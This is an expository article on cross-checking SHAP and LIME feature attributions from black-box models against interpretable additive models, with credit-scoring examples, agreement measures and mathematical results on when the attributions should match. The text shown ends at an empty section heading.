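# Cross-checking explanations from an interpretable model and a black box

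## Feature attributions and the problem of checking them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model with a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed. With some models, an analyst can read these numbers off the formula. With others, a separate method has to estimate them, and nobody can check the estimate by looking inside the model. Some analysts therefore train a second, readable model on the same data, explain both models and compare the lists. If the lists match, they take this as a sign that they can trust the estimate.

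Take a loan application. Suppose a lender predicts default from only two inputs, the size of the loan and the applicant's credit score, and scores one applicant with two models. One is a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. The other is an additive model, which adds one number for the loan and one for the credit score. Both work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of default. With invented numbers, the reasons might look like this:

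| | Boosted trees | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (average applicant) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Large loan | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Low credit score | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Total log-odds | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chance of default | 45% | 43% |

The boosted-tree model is a black box, which means that nobody can tell how it works from its form. The additive model is interpretable because its form shows what each input contributed. The numbers in the boosted-tree column are a post-hoc explanation, computed by a separate method after training.

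Real comparisons look similar. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained three models on loans from the LendingClub platform: a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost), and an explainable boosting machine, which is a type of additive model. XGBoost ranked credit score first and loan amount second, while the explainable boosting machine reversed the two. Schwartz and colleagues called the three top-ten lists "largely consistent". They wanted the rankings to help them pick inputs for a smaller model, but other analysts use the same kind of comparison as a check. The models were also about equally accurate. The probability of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 0.665 for the logistic regression and 0.674 for the explainable boosting machine, with XGBoost in between.

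### Reading contributions off a model

Logistic regression, the standard model in credit scoring, computes the log-odds as a weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of input j and $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. Raising $x_j$ by one unit, with everything else fixed, multiplies the odds of default by $e^{\beta_j}$. An input's contribution for one applicant is its coefficient times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. If the coefficient on loan size is 0.05 per thousand dollars, and the applicant wants 24,000 dollars when the average is 14,000, loan size contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

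An additive model swaps each straight line for a curve:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The function g sets the scale, which for a yes-or-no outcome is again the log-odds. Each $f_j$ can take any shape that fits the data, so risk might stay flat for loans up to 10,000 dollars and rise steeply above that.

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the explainable boosting machine in *InterpretML*. It learns these curves with small trees. Training cycles through the inputs, so one tree uses only loan size to correct the model's current errors, the next uses only credit score, and so on for thousands of rounds. Each correction is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. The program then combines the trees for each input into a single lookup table. To score an applicant, it adds one number from each table, and those numbers are the attribution.

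Explainable boosting machines can be harder to read in practice because they can include terms for pairs of inputs, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, whose values belong to both inputs jointly. In the LendingClub model, the pair term for income and loan amount assigned more risk to high earners with small loans than to low earners with large ones, although the two single curves ran in the directions a banker would expect. Sampling error is another difficulty. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that error bars on the curves usually require refitting the model many times, which takes a lot of computation and makes it hard to know which inputs truly matter. The curves are still an exact account of the fitted model, but another sample of borrowers might have produced different ones.

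A boosted-tree model is also a sum, but each tree can split on several inputs. The output of a tree that splits on loan size and then on credit score depends on both, and with hundreds of trees and dozens of inputs, the total cannot be separated into one contribution per input.

### SHAP and LIME

To explain models like that, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Their family of methods, SHAP, treats the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings. It reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes each time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

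In the loan example, suppose the boosted-tree model gives −1.4 with neither input known, −1.2 with only the loan known, −1.0 with only the credit score known, and −0.2 with both. If the loan is added first, it gets 0.2, which leaves 1.0 for the credit score. If the credit score is added first, it gets 0.4, which leaves 0.8 for the loan. The averages are 0.5 for the loan and 0.7 for the credit score, as in the table. They add up to 1.2, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. On their own, the two inputs would have moved the score by 0.2 and 0.4. The other 0.6 appears only when a large loan is combined with a low credit score. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another, and SHAP splits it evenly between the two.

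The general formula for input i is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all inputs, S is any subset that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The number of subsets doubles with every extra input, so programs avoid evaluating them all. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and works on any model, while Tree SHAP uses the structure of trees.

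Most models cannot run with a blank where the credit score should be, so someone has to choose how the value function, v, fills it. The interventional rule uses credit scores from other applicants, regardless of loan size. The observational rule uses scores typical of people who ask for loans of this size. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed that this choice can change which inputs the explanation includes. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from four inputs and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index an attribution of zero, while observational SHAP gave it a nonzero attribution because it correlates with inputs that the model does use.

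LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple linear model to the black box near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, often thousands, and runs each through the black box. It weights each copy by $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where D is the copy's distance from the original, so closer copies count more. Then it picks a handful of inputs and fits a weighted linear regression to the black box's outputs, and the coefficients are the explanation. The analyst chooses the width σ and the number of inputs to keep. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that any linear model may fit poorly if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, and they suggest measuring and reporting the fit.

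Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP explanations have the same mathematical form, a linear sum over inputs, but that LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values. An analyst can therefore run both methods correctly on the same model and get different attributions.

### True of the model, true of the data, stable across models

An attribution is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

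American lending law has a similar requirement. Lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, quote the official interpretation, which says those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A notice full of sensible banking reasons does not meet this requirement if it omits the input that led to the refusal.

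Whether an attribution is true of the data is a separate question from whether it is true to the model, and the answers can differ. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational SHAP can give credit to genes the model ignores, yet it found more of the 40 real causes than interventional SHAP did. The attributions less faithful to the model were therefore the better guide to the biology. On LendingClub loans, the same team tested faithfulness to the model instead. They reset each applicant's inputs to the average in order of importance, and interventional SHAP's ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against reading explanations of a model as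 explanations of the data.

An attribution is stable if another model of the same data would yield a similar one. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) measured how much SHAP values varied across 100 XGBoost models trained with identical settings but different random seeds. Many models can predict a dataset almost equally well, and these models, called the dataset's Rashomon set, may rely on different inputs. If one relies on income and another on credit score, a faithful method should give them different attributions. A method that gave every model the same attributions would be perfectly stable, but it would be useless for explaining any particular model.

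### Why there is no answer key

Lenders eventually find out whether a loan they made was repaid, so they can grade the model's predictions on those loans, but they have no similar way to grade its explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot grade them either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanations. Expert labels don't solve the problem, since they record what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make good decisions because the highlighting shows them which answers to trust, even though every explanation would be false.

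They are equally sceptical of models with a reputation for being readable, and hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the example of attention scores in neural networks. Researchers once read these scores directly as the importance of each word, although the scores apply to internal representations that have already mixed the words together. A logistic regression or a small additive model can be read much more reliably, because its sum is the whole computation. Madsen and colleagues describe a field split into two camps. One, which includes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, holds that only models designed for explanation can be explained faithfully. The other holds that black boxes can be too, with difficulty.

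Without a known correct explanation to compare against, researchers use indirect tests. They delete the inputs an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's score drops, keep only those inputs and check whether the score stays high, or change the inputs slightly and check whether the attribution predicts the change in score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

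Some tests are also easy to pass. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines consistency as the chance that two cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction. SHAP, unlike LIME, scores perfectly because its numbers always add up to the prediction. But a method that always assigned the whole total to the first input would also score perfectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem.

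Feature attributions are usually hard to check, except on additive models, whose formulas give each feature's contribution. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) reports that Kernel SHAP almost exactly recovered the contributions of an explainable boosting machine without pair terms. This is good evidence that Kernel SHAP is accurate on additive models, but weaker evidence that it is accurate on boosted trees, where interactions create more room for error.

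### Changing the method, changing the model

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) sorts comparisons of attributions by what the analyst holds fixed. Applying several attribution methods to one model tests whether the methods agree. *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* used LIME on a model already explained with SHAP and reported "local agreement". Applying one method to several models tests whether the models rely on the same inputs. In *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, SHAP rankings from two boosted-tree programs had a rank correlation of 0.978, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means identical order.

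The cross-check usually compares explanations that differ in both model and method, a case that Müller and colleagues expressly set aside. Schwartz and colleagues compared SHAP values from boosted trees with an explainable boosting machine's importance scores. *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* compared SHAP on XGBoost with a random forest's permutation importance, which measures how much worse the forest predicts after one input is shuffled. A mismatch could mean that the explanation of the black box is wrong, that the two models work differently, or that the two methods define a contribution differently. A match is also ambiguous, because both models learned from the same data and may share its strongest patterns whether or not the explanation is good.

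Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, made both kinds of comparison on one dataset, a survey of 442,067 Americans in which the models had to identify people who had had a heart attack. Tree SHAP's ranking of inputs for XGBoost had a rank correlation of 0.884 with the ranking given by an explainable boosting machine (EBM). They then ran post-hoc methods on the EBM itself, where the right ranking was known. Kernel SHAP reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, while LIME stayed at about 0.63. Tree SHAP's explanation of XGBoost was therefore closer to the EBM's ranking than either post-hoc explanation of the EBM was. Some of the shortfall may come from how each method credits pair terms, and Kernel SHAP might have improved further with more samples. Even so, the 0.884 does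 not measure how well Tree SHAP describes XGBoost.

The cross-check compares a black box's post-hoc attribution with the attribution from an interpretable model of the same data. The claim behind it is that agreement makes the black box's attribution more likely to be faithful, and that disagreement makes it less likely to be.

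## How the cross-check is carried out

There is no agreed protocol for the cross-check, but several studies have worked out parts of one. Most of the precautions are meant to ensure that any difference between the two attributions comes from the models, by keeping everything else that could cause a difference the same.

### Matching the models

The analyst starts by training both models on the same cases with the same inputs, and holds back the same test cases for both. The two models may still encode an input differently. A logistic regression needs a category such as employment type split into several yes-or-no columns, while some tree programs accept it as one column. The regression's list of contributions then has several small entries for employment type where the other model's list has a single large one. The analyst avoids this problem by adding up the contributions from those columns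 before ranking the inputs.

The next step is to compare the models' accuracy. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The ensembles had average test accuracies between 0.818 and 0.827, and the logistic regression had 0.792. Thackshanaramana counts all five as members of one Rashomon set, but the logistic regression was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ensemble. The trees may have captured patterns that a linear model cannot represent, in which case we would expect their attributions to differ from the logistic regression's. An analyst should decide how large an accuracy gap is tolerable before looking at any explanations.

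### One scale and one reference group

Both explanations have to describe the same kind of output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived separate Shapley values for the log-odds, probability and yes-or-no decision of a simple two-input model. The three explanations could differ in the sign of an input's attribution and in which input mattered most. For an applicant who is average on both inputs, the log-odds attributions are zero, but the probability attributions are positive whenever the average log-odds are above zero.

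This happens because probability is a curved function of log-odds. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. On the probability scale, the effect of a late payment therefore depends on everything else about the applicant, so even an additive model has interactions. Its contributions add up on the log-odds scale, which is therefore the natural choice. Black boxes are also affected. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the order of the important inputs in one tree model changed between the two scales.

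If a black box returns only probabilities, the analyst can convert them to log-odds before running SHAP. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this for models that often give their top answer a probability above 0.95. It first moves probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, where the log-odds would be infinite. The conversion is a standard option in the SHAP software and needs no extra runs of the model. It does not correct probabilities that are already too extreme, so some analysts calibrate them first.

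The two explanations also have to use the same value function and reference data. An additive model's own contributions usually measure each applicant against the average of the training data. The equivalent for the black box is interventional SHAP with the training data as the reference. A different reference can change the contributions a great deal. In the earlier logistic regression, a 24,000-dollar loan contributed +0.5 against an average of 14,000. Against a reference group of business borrowers who average 26,000, the same loan contributes −0.1 in the same model, so loan size becomes a reason for approval instead of refusal.

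Running SHAP against a full training set is slow, so many analysts use a few dozen cluster centres or a random sample instead, which can change the reference without their noticing. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested both shortcuts on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Cluster centres made repeated explanations more like each other but less like the explanation based on the full training data. In 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model, the top three inputs differed from those in the full-data explanation by more than the study's threshold.

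### The control

The analyst then also runs the post-hoc method on the interpretable model, even though that model's contributions are already known. If the model is purely additive, revealing the credit score changes its output by the same amount regardless of which other inputs SHAP has already revealed. The order of the inputs therefore doesn't matter, and interventional SHAP should reproduce the model's own contributions almost exactly.

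The analyst now has three lists: SHAP on the black box, SHAP on the additive model, and the additive model's own contributions. The two lists for the additive model should match. If they don't, the likely cause is the scale, the reference data or too few samples, which was part of the problem in the heart-attack survey. The two SHAP lists come from the same method, so a difference between them probably comes from the models.

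For the control to be valid, the analyst needs a rule for dividing pair terms between their inputs, or has to fit the additive model without them. The control also has to use the same program as the main comparison. Thackshanaramana explained the tree ensembles with Tree SHAP and the logistic regression with Kernel SHAP, using 1,000 samples, so checking Kernel SHAP on the logistic regression would show little about whether Tree SHAP's settings were right. If only Tree SHAP is fast enough for the black box, the analyst can at least run Kernel SHAP on a few dozen of the same cases to see whether the two programs agree.

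### Cases on which the models agree

Two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions for the same person, and the explanations for those predictions will then differ too. Thackshanaramana therefore compared explanations only for test cases on which all five models predicted the same outcome, on average 68.3% of them. The drawback is that the excluded third probably includes many borderline applicants, for whom a reliable explanation matters most.

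Agreement on the outcome is also weaker than agreement on the score. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 25% chance of default, and the two models give an applicant 48% and 33%. Both scores lead to refusal, but SHAP attributions add up to the difference between a model's score and its baseline, so if the baselines are the same, the two sets of attributions will have different totals. A stricter analyst would also require the two log-odds to be close.

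### Ordinary variation

Some disagreement would appear even if the analyst compared a black box with itself. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a neural network trained on German credit data refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The runs differ because SHAP relies on random sampling.

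To measure how much explanations normally vary, Hwang and colleagues use two random seeds, one for training the model and one for drawing SHAP's 100 reference cases. They try five values of one seed while holding the other fixed, then compare all ten pairs of explanations for each person. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and SHAP's sampling caused more on the larger ones. In a cross-check, the gap between the black box and the additive model means little unless it is larger than the gaps between reruns of each.

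The retrained models must actually differ, however. Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost with itself under different seeds, found a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, and concluded that variation in training explained none of the disagreement between model classes. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless each tree trains on a random subset of rows or columns. XGBoost does not do this by default, and Thackshanaramana used default settings, so the different seeds probably produced the same model. A better baseline uses random subsets or resampled data and includes a check that the models differ.

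### Measuring agreement in a loan case

Only now does the analyst compare the two attributions. Take an invented applicant and five inputs, with contributions in log-odds and each input ranked by the size of its contribution, ignoring the sign:

| Input | Black box | Rank | Additive model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.4 | 1 | +0.8 | 2 |
| Debt ratio | +0.9 | 2 | +1.1 | 1 |
| Account age | −0.3 | 3 | −0.4 | 4 |
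| Income | −0.2 | 4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Loan size | +0.1 | 5 | +0.3 | 5 |

The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between input j's two ranks and n is the number of inputs. Four inputs differ by one rank and loan size doesn't move, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of inputs instead. It takes the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number in opposite order, and divides by the number of pairs. Here eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are not, which gives 0.6. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only "a rank correlation of 0.6" may form a different impression from one who sees 0.8.

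Other measures come from what users look for. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them thought that the raw numbers from different explanation methods were not directly comparable. They paid attention to the top inputs, their order and their signs, so Krishna and colleagues built measures from those:

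- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k largest inputs that appear in both lists. In the loan case the top three share late payments and debt ratio, so the overlap is 2 of 3.
- **Rank agreement** counts only shared inputs that hold the same position. For the top three it is zero.
- **Sign agreement** is the share of inputs that push the score in the same direction in both lists. All five do. Krishna and colleagues count only inputs that are in both top-k lists, and by that rule the top three score 2 of 3.

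Some studies report top-k overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. In *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, two boosted-tree models shared four of their top five inputs. Their overlap is 0.8, but their Jaccard index is 0.667. For the loan applicant, the Jaccard index of the top three inputs is 0.5.

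For this applicant, the signs all match between the two models and Spearman's correlation is high, well above the 0.5 below which Thackshanaramana considers disagreement substantial. But the top reason differs, so a lender who had to give one main reason for refusal would name late payments under one model and debt ratio under the other.

The two lists can also agree by chance, especially when there are few inputs. With five inputs, if one list were shuffled at random, Spearman's correlation would reach 0.8 or more in 8 of the 120 possible orders, or about 7% of the time. The top three would share at least two inputs 70% of the time, so an overlap of two of three is very weak evidence. Matching signs can also be weak evidence, since any reasonable model of loans will learn that late payments raise the risk.

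Rankings can also exaggerate disagreement. Account age and income swap places in the loan case, but they are only 0.1 apart in each model, so a slightly different training sample might swap them back. The swap at the top is more serious, because the gaps there are 0.5 and 0.3. Hwang and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They compared repeated explanations with simulated ones, using random divisions of a fixed total as the benchmark for distances and random shuffles of a shared order as the benchmark for rankings. On Give Me Some Credit, the distance between the lists of raw numbers almost never exceeded its benchmark, but the difference between the top three inputs exceeded its benchmark in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. These results show how easily the choice of measure can change the conclusion, though the percentages are not absolute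 rates of failure, because the benchmarks depend on settings that Hwang and colleagues chose.

When both explanations use log-odds and the same reference, the raw numbers become comparable after all, and the analyst can compare whole curves. The additive model already has a curve $f_j$ for each input. For the black box, the analyst plots each test applicant's SHAP value for input j against the value of that input, and averages the points within narrow bands to get a second curve, $h_j$. After shifting both curves to average zero, the difference is

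$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|h_j(x_{ij}) - f_j(x_{ij})\right|$$

where the sum runs over the n test applicants and $x_{ij}$ is applicant i's value for input j. Two models might both rank debt ratio first while one raises the risk steadily and the other only above 40%. A rank correlation would miss this. The scatter around the black box's curve is useful too. If applicants with the same debt ratio get very different SHAP values for it, the black box is using an interaction, and a purely additive model cannot have one.

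### Conditions for a meaningful comparison

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, turn much of this matching into a general principle. Their taxonomy, published in July 2026, classifies attribution methods by the choices behind them. These include the value function, the reference, the way the method alters a case, and, for methods that move gradually from the reference to the case, the path they take. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement between two methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share these four choices. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model". They propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

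1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way.
2. Compare the value functions and the references.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and the output, the definition of the inputs, the reference, the value function, the sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, random seeds and error, checks that the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are scrambled, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. For a cross-check, an analyst could fill it in once for each model and look for answers that differ. This would help with one of their own examples, which explains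 a boosted-tree credit model's probability of default using 1,000 reference cases. Comparing that explanation with the log-odds contributions of an explainable boosting machine would fail the first step of the protocol.

Sarpong and Commey wrote the protocol for two methods that explain one model, and they exclude models that are readable by design. With two models, an analyst also has to match accuracy and predictions and allow for retraining. Once the choices match and the approximation error is small, any remaining disagreement comes mainly from differences between the models. Careful matching therefore makes the cross-check a better measure of how similar the two models are, but this similarity does not establish whether the black box's explanation is faithful.

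### Reading the result

Before looking at the lists, the analyst should choose the measure, the level that counts as agreement and the score that passes the control. Agreement between methods can have causes other than accuracy: a catalogue of evaluation techniques from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites a warning that checking one explanation method against another may carry over biases that both share. Each possible result leaves several hypotheses open:

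| Black box and additive model | Control | Hypotheses still open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Passed | The black box's explanation is faithful and the models rely on similar inputs. Or the explanation misses interactions that the control could not test, and matches only on the strongest patterns in the data. Or the measure is too coarse to show a difference. |
| Agree | Failed | The method's errors are too small to affect this measure. Or the errors hide a real difference between the models. Or the control failed over pair terms, and the method works well on the black box. |
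| Disagree | Passed | Both explanations are faithful and the models rely on different inputs. Or the method works on additive models but fails on the black box's interactions. Or the gap is no larger than retraining would produce. |
| Disagree | Failed | The scale, reference or number of samples is wrong. Or the method is unreliable even on simple models. Or the models also differ, which the analyst cannot tell until the control passes. |

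## Mathematical results on when two models' attributions should agree

One can calculate exact SHAP values by hand for very simple models, which rules out sampling error. Even then, correct explanations of two good models can disagree if one model has an interaction that the other lacks, or if the inputs are correlated.

### Identical functions get identical attributions

The SHAP formula uses a model only through v(S), an average of the model's outputs that does not involve the coefficients or trees inside. Exact SHAP values therefore depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, the value function and the reference data. If a neural network and a logistic regression computed the same function, they would get the same attributions for every applicant. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, consider this a reasonable requirement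 for any attribution method.

One popular program fails to meet it. Tree SHAP comes in an interventional variant, which uses a reference dataset, and a path-dependent variant, which doesn't need one. When a tree splits on an unknown input, the path-dependent variant follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Those shares depend on the order of the splits. Filom and colleagues built two trees that compute the same function of two inputs but split on them in a different order. In a region containing 27% of the cases, their numbers give these attributions:

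| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with the second input | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with the first input | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The two trees compute the same function but have different most important inputs. They fit the data about equally well at their first split, so training could plausibly produce either one. Using the interventional variant in a cross-check avoids this source of disagreement.

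The formula has another useful property. It only adds and subtracts averages, so for any two models f and g with the same value function and reference data,

$$\phi_j(f) - \phi_j(g) = \phi_j(f-g)$$

Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's gives the same result as computing attributions for the difference between the two models' outputs. Studying how the models differ is therefore enough to predict whether their explanations will agree.

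### Linear and additive models

Take a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and the interventional value function. While $x_j$ is unknown, its term contributes the average, $w_j E[x_j]$. Once $x_j$ is known, the term contributes $w_j x_j$. Nothing else in the sum changes, whichever other inputs are already known, so

$$v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S) = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$$

for every S. SHAP averages this difference over all orders, and the average of a constant is the constant itself:

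$$\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$$

This is the contribution that an analyst reads off a logistic regression. Lundberg and Lee derived the formula assuming independent inputs, but Chen and colleagues note that the interventional value function gives the same result when the inputs are correlated. Two linear models therefore get the same attributions for every applicant only if their coefficients match on every input that varies.

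The same cancellation occurs when the model uses curves instead of straight lines, and the attribution becomes $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(x_j)]$. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove a more general result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. A model has order n if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most n inputs, so a purely additive model has order 1 and an explainable boosting machine with pair terms has order 2. They also define explanations of order n, which assign a number to every group of up to n inputs, so ordinary SHAP values have order 1. They show that an explanation recovers the model's terms exactly if its order is at least as high as the model's.

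The theorem holds for the interventional value function however strongly the inputs are correlated, but it requires independent inputs for the observational value function, which many mathematical papers call the conditional value function. When Bordt and von Luxburg ran Kernel SHAP on a purely additive model, the values for one input lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that input.

If a model contains interactions, ordinary SHAP has to fold them into the single inputs, and it does so in equal shares:

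$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the part of the output that appears only when inputs i and j are known together, and $f_{ijk}$ is the part that appears only when i, j and k are all known. An input that takes part in several interactions can still get an attribution of zero if their positive and negative contributions cancel. Different functions can have the same SHAP values, so nobody can tell from one list of attributions whether the model is additive.

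Equal sharing also supplies the rule for pair terms that the control needs when an explainable boosting machine has them. Filom and colleagues show that its exact interventional SHAP values follow from its own lookup tables. For a table $f_{kj}$, input k receives

$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl[f_{kj}(x_k,x_j) - E f_{kj}(X_k,x_j) + E f_{kj}(x_k,X_j) - E f_{kj}(X_k,X_j)\bigr]$$

where capital letters mark inputs averaged over the reference data. An analyst might be tempted to give each input half of the table entry, but a pair table can also hold effects that belong to one input alone. The averages in the formula take care of these.

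### An interaction can reverse a sign

Suppose a black box computes $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and average zero. The additive model with the smallest squared error is $g = x_1 + x_2$. It cannot capture any of the product, because $2x_1x_2$ averages zero at every fixed value of $x_1$ and at every fixed value of $x_2$. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$, the value functions are:

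| Known inputs | Black box | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | −2 | −2 |
| Both | −5 | −1 |

In the black box, revealing $x_1$ first raises the output by 1. Revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the output from −2 to −5, a change of −3. These changes average −1. For $x_2$, the changes are −2 and −6, which average −4. The additive model's attributions are +1 and −2.

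Both outputs are negative, so the two models predict the same label if the cut-off is zero. Both explanations are exact, yet $x_1$ counts against this person in one model and in their favour in the other. Restricting the comparison to cases with matching labels would not exclude this one. A rank correlation would also miss the difference in sign, because both lists put $x_2$ first. Thackshanaramana's 2026 theorem concerns similar disagreements between whole model classes.

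The example is extreme, though, because the additive model predicts the black box's output poorly. If both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, it leaves two thirds of the variance in f unexplained, and the sign of $x_1$'s attribution flips in 16% of cases. If the coefficient on the product falls from 2 to 0.5, the additive model leaves 11% of the variance unexplained, and the sign flips in only about 3 cases in 100,000. An analyst who requires the two models' predictions to match closely will therefore see fewer reversals of this kind.

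Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a general bound that explains why. For SHAP with the conditional value function,

$$E\sum_j\bigl[\phi_j(f)-\phi_j(g)\bigr]^2 \le E\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]$$

so two models that make similar predictions on the data must have similar attributions on average. When the inputs are independent, the two value functions coincide and the bound covers both. In the example with coefficient 2, the right side is 4 and the left side is 2. The bound is an average, however, and individual applicants can still get quite different explanations.

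### Accuracy as a test for interactions

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove that SHAP fully describes a model only if the model has no interactions, as defined by the conditional value function. To test whether SHAP is reliable on a dataset, they advise training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model easily matches the black box's accuracy or easily reproduces its predictions, they say SHAP "can generally be trusted" on that dataset. Otherwise, the black box is probably using interactions that SHAP does not separate.

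In their experiments on tabular data, a purely additive model did worse than a neural network, but an additive model with some interaction terms did slightly better than the network. On hourly bike rentals, the network left 6.59% of the variance unexplained, the purely additive model 17.4%, and the model with interactions 6.23%. In predicting the tree species on a plot of land, the three models were 80.4%, 72.4% and 82.2% accurate, respectively. The gap between network and additive model was much larger for photographs of 200 bird species, where an image network was 65.0% accurate and a model that added up separate contributions from patches of the image was 33.2% accurate.

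A large accuracy gap is a good reason for caution, because it suggests that the black box has learned something an additive summary cannot capture, although it could also mean that the additive model was badly trained, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge. A small gap is weaker evidence, and even equal accuracy doesn't show that the black box is additive. Bordt and von Luxburg measured how much several models relied on interactions and found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, used very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. Checking whether the additive model closely reproduces the black box's predictions is a much stronger test, because it compares the two models directly instead of comparing each with the outcomes.

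### Duplicate inputs

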